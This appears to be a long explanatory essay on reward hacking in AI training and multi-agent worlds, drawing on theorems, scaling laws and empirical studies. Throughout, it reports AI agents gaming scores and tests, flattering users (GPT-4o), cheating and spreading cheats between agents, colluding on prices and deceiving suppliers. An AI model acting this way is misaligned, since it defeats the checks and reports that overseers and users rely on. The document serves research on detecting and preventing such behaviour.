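Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem an exact form. Call the designer's real aim the true reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

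Suppose an agent on the island can follow one of three policies, and the designer rewards wood:

| Policy | Proxy (wood) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Gathers fallen branches | 1 | 1 |
| Fells some trees and replants | 2 | 2 |
| Strips the island bare | 3 | 0 |

Wood would be a safe reward if the agent could only gather branches or replant, but it is hackable because the agent can also strip the island. During training, the true value would double before falling to zero, so early success is poor evidence that a proxy is safe.

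Skalse and colleagues proved that it is almost impossible to design a proxy with no such pair if the agent may follow any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. A proxy is then unhackable only if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return, or if the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, meaning it ranks all policies in the same order. A trivial reward is useless for training, and to write an equivalent one the designer would already have to know how to rank everything the agent might do.

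Their example of a cleaning robot helps explain why. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because the one missing room is never enough to reverse a ranking. But the ranking can reverse if the robot can also choose at random whether to clean. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, earns 0.5 on both measures. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy.

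The theorem still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. This is only mildly reassuring, because the designer may not have chosen such a proxy.

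A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, however, because training may never reach the bad policy. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a robot that solved climate change would get a low score for washing dishes, but it's very unlikely to learn to solve climate change by accident. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition that is closer to what most designers worry about. Under it, hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some base policy, such as typical human driving. If gathering branches is the base policy, stripping the island counts as hacking because the true reward falls from 1 to 0. If stripping the island had a true reward of 1.5, Skalse and colleagues would still call the proxy hackable, but the looser definition would not count the result as hacking.

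A learned model of a world can mislead an agent just as a reward can. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers agents that practise in such a model, as SIMA 2 did in Genie 3. The model is exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real world. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of policies to choose from, and that even a short list of policies is not guaranteed to prevent it in general. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell an early case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research. An agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game.

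### How far a designer can push a proxy

The theorem shows that a proxy can fail, but not how soon. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge a language model at every stage of training would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. At first the scores from both the small and large reward models rose, but later the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

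For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

R = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from, so it measures how much training has changed the agent. The constant a reflects how much real improvement the proxy brings, b reflects how badly it misleads the agent later, and log is the natural logarithm. With a = 3 and b = 1, the curve looks like this:

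| Distance from the start, d | True reward, R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 |
| 25 | −5.5 |

The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = 2, so the reward peaks at d = e² ≈ 7.4. The reward returns to zero when log d = 3, at d ≈ 20. By then the agent is no better than before training, although its proxy score has risen throughout.

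Larger reward models made b smaller, so the agent could train for longer before the true reward fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The true reward peaked at about the same distance for larger and smaller language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

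Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mostly because of behaviour unlike anything the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to answers that have become far too long. Random errors in the proxy don't easily explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops.

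Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the divergence, or d². Once K exceeds about log M, more training brings no further benefit and may do harm.

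This limits how much additional data helps. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9 and the logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so a designer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the safe divergence and raises the best achievable improvement by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

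A designer can't use this formula alone to set a safe limit for the island. The limit depends on how well judgements of one situation carry over to another, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses up far more divergence than picking the best of many answers. Both studies also used written answers and a model in place of people, so they leave out the error that can arise when people approve of something that isn't what they want.

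### When people are the judges

In the 2012 BotPrize, a contest for programs that play the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004, two bots scored higher for humanness than the human players did on average. Roughly equal numbers of bots and people played together. Besides their usual weapons, players carried a gun for tagging opponents as human or bot, and the prize went to the bot that human judges most often took for a person. According to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*, the two bots shared the prize with a humanness rating of 52%, while the people averaged 40%.

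With equal numbers of bots and people, a judge guessing at random would have tagged the people as human half the time. The judges did worse than that, evidently because they were looking for signs of humanity that the bots displayed more reliably than the people did.

One winner, described in *MirrorBot*, copied the behaviour of other players. The other, UT^2, learned to fight through a process modelled on evolution. Its makers told UT Austin News that a bot evolved only to eliminate enemies would develop perfect aim, which isn't very human, so they made its aim worse during fast movement and at long range. They also made it hold grudges, because people chase particular enemies even when it doesn't help them. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen explain in *UT^2* that the bot replayed recorded human movements when it got stuck. They had noticed that people didn't get very high ratings in earlier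 contests either, and wondered whether having to judge each other changed how everybody played.

Although the bots did not learn from the judges' tags, the contest gives a good idea of what training on those tags would do. An agent that played exactly as people do would score about 40%, and could still raise its score by playing differently.

Training on human judgements produced a similar problem in a 2017 OpenAI experiment, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. People watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Training reinforced whatever the judges approved, so the agent could learn this without intending to deceive anyone. The researchers addressed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The Playhouse raters also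 saw everything from one point of view and could have made the same kind of mistake.

The problem reached far more people on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

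The new version did well in the usual automated evaluations, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to release it. Several things changed at once, so it's unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode is still strong evidence that user approval can stay high while a model gets worse, which is the problem with agent C on the island.

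### When a game or an AI model keeps the score

Agents can exploit weaknesses in game scores. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases from across AI research, most of them reported for the first time by the scientists involved. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and repeatedly killed monsters. They made little progress towards the game's goal, which is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface.

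Agents in StarCraft II, a game of battles between armies, earned reward for damaging the enemy. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time. The agents let these shields recover and damaged them again instead of destroying the units. If destroying a unit earns 100 and damaging a recovered shield earns another 50, an agent that lets the shield recover four times before destroying the unit earns 300. The reward had seemed sensible because in most battles, causing damage and winning go together.

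Rewarding only winning, without such extra points, can also fail. Other StarCraft agents trained this way learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought quite well on their behalf. The score measured victory correctly, but the agents hadn't learned to win. A reward for winning is safe only if the world offers no unintended way to win, which is hard to guarantee in an open-ended world because there are an enormous number of ways to do most things.

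In Minecraft, an agent that had learned from videos of people playing found a way to get credit for making tools without making them, which left it without the tools it needed for later tasks. A version trained on only the first few minutes of people's games didn't do this, perhaps because it had a stronger tendency to make basic tools properly. Human examples can evidently help prevent this problem, depending on which ones are used.

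AI judges have failed in similar ways. One system used a language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The first model added comments saying that a simple puzzle needed advanced skills, and the second labelled the puzzle accordingly. In another project, a program searched for requests that would make a chatbot respond unsafely, but it found text that made the AI judge classify safe responses as unsafe. Both judges had broad knowledge of language but still misjudged text that their training had not prepared them for.

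These cases can't show how common the problem is, because people don't collect examples of rewards that worked. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, measured it more systematically. They added opportunities to cheat to 21 text games, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the rules. Software recorded whether a model used one, so their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, doesn't depend on a judge that might also be fooled.

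They tested 12 models, none of them among today's strongest, in runs of three games each. On average, the models cheated at least once in 17.2% of runs, but this varied a good deal with the opportunity:

| Opportunity | Share of runs in which models used it |
|---|---|
| Bug in the rules | 34.8% |
| Opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| File containing the solution | 12.7% |
| Way to alter what the opponent reads | 3.8% |

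The averages for individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model that rarely used one opportunity to cheat might often use another, so a designer can't test for one kind of cheating and assume the model will avoid the others.

In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it made it less common but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less when told this. When models kept their memory from one game to the next, those that had cheated once nearly always cheated again.

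The overall rate doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use, because Roth and colleagues planted the opportunities. Some recorded cases also aren't clearly dishonest. The instructions in the main test didn't say which files the model could open, and a model might open one out of curiosity or trigger a bug by mistake. But some models acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them, which is hard to explain as an accident.

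### Whether training teaches agents to seek reward

Training can reinforce a boat's habit of circling for points without the boat having any concept of points. A language model might learn a more general habit of working out what its grader (whatever scores its behaviour, such as a program, a person or another model) rewards, and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking.

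Ordinary tests can't easily detect it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about their wishes behaves exactly like one that cares about the grader. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.
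3. They gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They put these beliefs in documents rather than in the task instructions because a capable model might recognise an instruction about graders as a test.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

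| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On a set of coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the influence of other authorities relative to each other changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that training had made the model more responsive to graders specifically than that the later version had just learned more from the documents.

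Rewarding models for cheating seems to make them shift further towards the grader's preference. An ordinary copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted by an average of 33 percentage points, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86. An exploit that a designer tolerates in one game could therefore affect how an agent behaves elsewhere.

The result may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The study was much less extensive than the original, but it gives some reason to think that reward-seeking depends on the details of training.

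*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model.

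Suppose a habit earns reward in only one game. If an agent trains equally on ten games, training reinforces the habit in a tenth of the agent's attempts. With a thousand games, the share falls to a thousandth. Working out what the grader rewards, however, can help in every game. This is awkward for designers of open-ended worlds, because varied tasks stopped the agents in XLand from learning only a few narrow skills, but the same variety may also teach agents to attend to the score.

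A reward-seeking agent might treat people in a shared world very well as long as it believed that doing so affected its score. If it decided that nobody was scoring it, nothing in its training would guarantee the same behaviour. Training it in more situations may not help, since an agent that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks in those situations too.

### What the remedies have achieved

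Designers usually begin by fixing the environment, which often stops the exploit they have found. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was rewarded for seeing new screens in the game Pokémon Red. It stayed in the first town watching the moving water and flowers until its designer required a bigger difference before a screen counted as new. It then explored the rest of the map. In a real fusion reactor, an agent controlling the plasma used magnetic coils in a way that strained the machine. The researchers removed its access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

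But someone has to notice an exploit before anyone can fix it, and in the reactor they noticed it on real equipment. The hide-and-seek agents kept finding new flaws after their designers had fixed old ones. Earlier agents in NetHack had never found the hallucination trick that Motif's agent used to "reach" the Oracle, so a world may seem free of exploits only because no agent capable of finding them has been tried in it.

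The designer can also use feedback to correct the proxy reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one method and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This rules out hacking in the looser sense of *Correlated Proxies*. The guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, so the agent may still behave badly.

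When the reward comes from a model of people's judgements, the designer can keep collecting new judgements and training the reward model again. Gao and colleagues calculated what this should achieve. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

With a = 3, b = 1 and d = 20, a single reward model leaves the true reward at about 0.1. With four stages, each covers a distance of 5 and adds about 7, for a total of nearly 28. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which the paper did not test. The Playhouse agents gave some practical support for using stages when they got better at building towers after a second round of feedback. But new judgements don't correct mistakes that the judges keep making. If OpenAI had collected more thumbs-up ratings for the flattering GPT-4o,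 for example, those ratings might well have made the model worse.

Several independent signals could catch what one misses. If three judges each overlook a particular trick 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it 0.1% of the time, but if they share the same blind spot, the figure is still 10%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation, though the models' mistakes, like those of AI judges, are unlikely to be fully independent.

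How the designer combines the signals also matters. If the designer adds them together, an agent can make up for a low score from one judge by fooling another. Counting only the lowest score means the agent has to satisfy every judge, but one unreasonable judge can then hold back good behaviour. OpenAI's extra signal did harm partly because it went into the same total as the main one. The expert testers' unease was more independent of user approval, and would have been more useful as a reason to stop.

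The most direct remedy is to limit optimisation. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no higher true reward at any given distance, though they warn that other settings might change this. Stopping early can work very well if the designer knows when to stop. In the example with a = 3 and b = 1, stopping at a distance of 7.4 gives the best possible result, but the designer can't tell from the proxy when the agent has reached that point. The designer therefore has to test the agent separately at intervals, perhaps with people who took no part in the training.

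Based on their theorem, Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then checking that policy before anyone uses it. This suits an agent whose training ends. An agent in an open-ended world is supposed to keep learning, so it will eventually reach any fixed limit on how far it may change. Each time it does, the designer has to stop the learning or collect a new round of judgements.

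## What changes when many agents and people share a world

Collecting a new round of judgements is harder when the judges disagree. The theory of reward hacking is about whether a proxy can lead an agent away from the true reward, and it assumes there is only one. In a shared world, each person may want something different, and the result usually depends on several agents. The designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts and which agent to credit. Some failures are also possible only with more than one agent.

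### Whose judgement counts

Suppose an agent builds a bell tower on the island and rings the bell every few minutes. One person loves it and gives 40 marks of +1. Four others can't stand it and give 2 marks of −1 each. The marks add up to 40 − 8 = +32, so an agent rewarded with the sum would keep ringing the bell. If the designer averages each person's marks and then averages across people, the result is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = −0.6, and the agent would learn to stop.

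When an agent's reward is the sum of everyone's ratings, whoever rates most often has the most influence. People who notice this have a reason to rate everything as often as they can, and the agent has a reason to find the most frequent rater and stay close to them. Cobot's designers kept a separate value function for each person partly to prevent this.

The mean per person can be gamed in other ways. Somebody can gain influence by joining under several names. An agent can raise its average by avoiding people who dislike it, because people who give no marks are left out of the calculation. The designer could count silent people as zero, but then ten people who aren't paying attention would turn −0.6 into −0.2, so an unpopular agent could raise its score by working in front of a crowd. The mean also gives a passer-by's careless mark the same weight as a mark from somebody who sleeps next to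 the tower.

If people can choose the size of their marks, they also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people tell an agent how many trees to fell: 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. The mean is 38 and the median, the middle answer, is 30. If the last person says 190 instead, the mean rises to 58 but the median stays the same. The median is much harder to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how much the person who said 10 needs the trees.

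No rule solves this in general. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that use no chance and pick one winner from three or more options, any of which could win. Every such rule either gives one person complete control or sometimes rewards people for misreporting what they want. The median avoids both problems only because, in the question about trees, the options lie on a line and everybody prefers numbers closer to their own.

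A designer could give everyone a fixed budget of marks per hour, so that giving 40 marks to the bell tower leaves fewer for anything else. People would then have a reason to save their marks for what matters to them, although they could still trade them with each other.

### Which agent earned the reward

Suppose a bridge is worth 10 to the island and needs two builders. Three agents start with 5 pieces of wood each. Two of them use all their wood on the bridge, and the third does nothing. Here is what each would earn under five rules:

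| Rule | Builder 1 | Builder 2 | Idler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual score (wood held) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Relative score (own wood minus the others' average) | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Equal team reward | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference reward | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The individual score penalises the builders, and the relative score is worse because an agent can raise it by harming others. If an agent spends one piece of wood to burn four of everybody else's, its individual score falls by 1 but its relative score rises by 3. Agents can also gain by harming others in any contest with a single winner, so the view that winning is reward enough has the same problem.

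An equal team reward removes the reason for sabotage, but it gives idle agents as much as those that build. The hiders in hide-and-seek all received the same reward, whether or not they had moved a box. This may not matter much in a small team. With 50 agents, each one's reward depends mostly on what the other 49 did, so it is very hard for an agent to learn whether its own work helped.

A difference reward gives each agent the team's result minus the result the team would have had without that agent:

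Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

If either builder is removed, there is no bridge, so each builder earns 10 − 0 = 10. If the idler is removed, the bridge still gets built, so the idler earns 10 − 10 = 0. The subtracted part doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in its behaviour that raises its own reward by 1 also raises the team's result by 1. The agent therefore can't gain at the team's expense. The subtraction also removes much of the variation in agent i's reward that the other agents cause.

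Under the rule, if all three agents build, none of them earns anything, because the bridge would survive the loss of any one of them. An agent that starts building alone also earns nothing until another joins, which makes the first bridge hard to discover by trial and error.

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a result that avoids the first problem. Each agent gets the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. If all three agents are builders, the second to join always completes the bridge. Each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each gets about 3.3. But an exact calculation requires the result for every possible group, and 50 agents can form more than a million billion groups.

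Both methods require the designer to know what would have happened without an agent. In a simulation, the designer can run the hour again with that agent removed. The designer can't rerun an hour with real people, whose reactions may matter a lot. If A hadn't built the bridge, the two people might have built one themselves, and A's real contribution would be much smaller than 10. A difference reward also keeps any fault in the team's score. If G counts wood, an agent that cuts down every tree on the island earns a very large difference reward.

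### Failures that need several parties

Even with a sensible reward for each agent, the combination can go wrong. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes five ways in which an agent can end up with a worse result because of what other agents do:

- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them didn't anticipate. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.
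- Coordination failure: agents get in each other's way although their goals are compatible. Scientists whose work benefits everybody compete for the same funds, and the time they spend on applications is lost to research.
- Adversarial optimisation: one agent exploits the gaps in another's model of the world. A chess program can learn which openings its opponent plays worst and choose those.
- Input spoofing and filtering: somebody feeds an agent false evidence or hides true evidence from it. Sellers can post fake reviews, or discourage unhappy customers from writing any.
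- Goal co-option: an opponent gains control of a system that the victim runs on or relies on. By changing a limited number of labels in a program's training data, an attacker can make the program much less accurate.

Accidental steering is particularly awkward for a designer because each agent may look fine alone. In one of Manheim's models, the shared benefit equals the agents' combined activity up to a threshold, beyond which that activity does harm. Suppose the threshold is 10 tonnes of fish and three groups fish in separate bays. If each catches 3 tonnes, the benefit is 9. If each catches 4, the total passes the threshold, the fish population collapses and the result is −12. Each group sees only that its own catch has risen by one tonne.

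An agent can inflate its approval marks without faking any of them by filtering, or choosing when to ask. If it asks for a mark only when somebody is laughing, it will collect better marks than it deserves.

Limiting how hard an agent optimises helps against ordinary reward hacking, but gives only partial protection in a shared world. Manheim points out that it can stop an agent from exploiting others or over-optimising by accident, but doesn't protect that agent from being exploited.

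### How cheating spreads

Manheim's five failures leave an agent worse off by its own standards, but an agent can also pick up a bad habit from its neighbours and score better for it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test. The agents were released language models that received no training during the experiments.

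In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' programs. These results, from several experiments, are all for the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

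Agents may copy an accepted cheat because the label seems to give permission, or because the code shows them how to pass. Both seem to matter. With the code unchanged, Vaid added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. That is still a lot of copying for a method the agents knew the audit had rejected.

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this. A designer can therefore prompt cheating just by explaining how the scoring works.

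Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the planted cheater's neighbours were assigned a cheating neighbour, so part of that gap could have other causes. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, which suggests that the habit of cheating doesn't always last.

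Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with one faulty test. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread without training, but they don't show how often it would spread on an island where agents build bridges.

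Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models on documents about testing software, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for passing tests. The models learned to pass without solving the problems, for example by adding a file that makes failed tests appear as passes. The researchers then showed these models' programs to 14 other models that hadn't had this training, and gave those 14 new problems to solve.

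Given ten examples from one cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it cheated in 24.9% of cases, which a designer who tests only first attempts would miss. It is also risky to judge a model by its family, since Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour here contrasts with that of Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments.

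Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Suppose a small share x of the passing programs in circulation are cheats, and each agent looks at k of them. The chance that it sees a cheat is about kx. If it then cheats with probability θ, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability u, the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is about

x′ ≈ (kθ / u) x

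Cheating spreads if kθ/u is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Suppose agents look at five programs (k = 5) and copy a cheat 10% of the time (θ = 0.1). If the tasks are easy and u is 0.8, the factor is about 0.63, and honest solutions replace the cheats. If the tasks are hard and u is 0.3, the factor is about 1.67, and the cheats multiply. The experiments partly supported this, since cheating lasted longer in chains of agents working on hard tasks. This is a reason to doubt that a designer should make the world demanding, because rare cheating can become common in a harder world.

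Cheating can also win an agent more work. When models had to assign each task to one of four agents, several chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it, apparently because the cheating agent had a better record of passing tests. Separate agents that reviewed the code blocked most cheats, but they also rejected some genuine solutions, and most reviewers let more cheats through when they could see that the program had passed the tests.

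The cheats in these experiments came from planted or specially prepared agents, apart from some of Vaid's. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less controlled case. Agents were proving mathematical theorems, and one discovered that changing what the symbols in a theorem meant made an unsolved problem trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques.

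In a world with people, a public approval mark could act like the "accepted" label. If everyone can see the flatterer's marks, the other agents can learn what earns approval without training. Vaid recommends that a system accept only work that has passed hidden tests. On the island, the designer could keep marks private until someone has checked the behaviour that earned them.

### Competing for an audience or for money

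Agents can also push each other towards bad behaviour by competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition in which everyone gives up something they value to keep up.) Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played twenty simulated people with different personalities, who chose between the two messages. The model then trained on the message most of them preferred. In one version, it also learned to predict their comments.

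The training made the messages more successful, and in nine out of ten comparisons it also made some kind of harmful content more common. These are some of the results for the version with comments, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Model and problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Qwen, disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% |
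| Llama, misleading claims in sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Llama, disinformation in social media posts | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report the first of these as a 188.6% increase, which is correct but sounds larger than three extra posts in a hundred. The change in sales pitches is about one extra in 300. Disinformation fell in Llama's social media posts, so training a model to win an audience doesn't always increase disinformation. The simulated audience was at least somewhat realistic, since real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 cases.

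The results are good evidence that a majority vote can reward dishonesty, but it is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. A model trained to please people without competing might learn to exaggerate in the same way. The study did not test this, because it compared the trained models with untrained ones.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by Andon Labs, agents compete for money instead. Each runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. In the single-player version, a model's score is its final bank balance, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The agents do not train on this score.

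Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a run in which three models could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price, then sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 price truces in total, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Claude had recognised that fixing prices might break American competition law, but later moved towards fixing them anyway.

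A high price hurts customers, so they were probably better off when an agent broke one of these truces. A designer who rewarded agents for keeping their promises to each other would have rewarded the cartel. Cooperation between agents is good for people only if its aim is something people want.

The next set of models did not collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives their average balances alone and in competition:

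| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

All three agents made less money when they had rivals, as one would expect if competition kept prices down. But they all deceived their suppliers too. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate deliveries. An agent without rivals could gain from the same tricks, because suppliers aren't competitors. Whether or not agents have rivals, a score that counts only money gives them no reason to treat suppliers fairly.

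### What agents do in large worlds

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reported on Emergence World, a simulation by the AI company Emergence that can run for weeks or months. The study looked at how common language models interact and share resources to achieve their goals. Some of the agents went on crime sprees. The researchers think this happened because the models had time to develop distinct personalities. Or the models may have been acting out familiar stories about desperate people. Running the same models for just as long with plenty of resources would help to distinguish these explanations.

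Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) gives more detail about what its agents were trying to do. In an experiment called Civ50, Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and Olam Labs put 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol in a Minecraft world for three hours with one goal, "Build a thriving civilization." The agents could message each other and share files. The goal was given as an instruction rather than a reward, and the report describes no training.

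Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree they could reach from their starting point. This looks like accidental steering, since no single agent could have cleared the area so quickly. An agent called Ada became the leader, apparently because her name came first in the directory. On the first night, 22 agents died. They came back to life and lost only what they were carrying, but the survivors became much more cautious. They spent most of the remaining time in crowded shelters, where they set up a food ledger, written rules and permits. After the third night, Ada told everybody to stop optional building and wait indoors for short tasks.

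快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese news report on the project, adds that four agents spent 11 minutes discussing who should be in charge of fertiliser for one wheat field.

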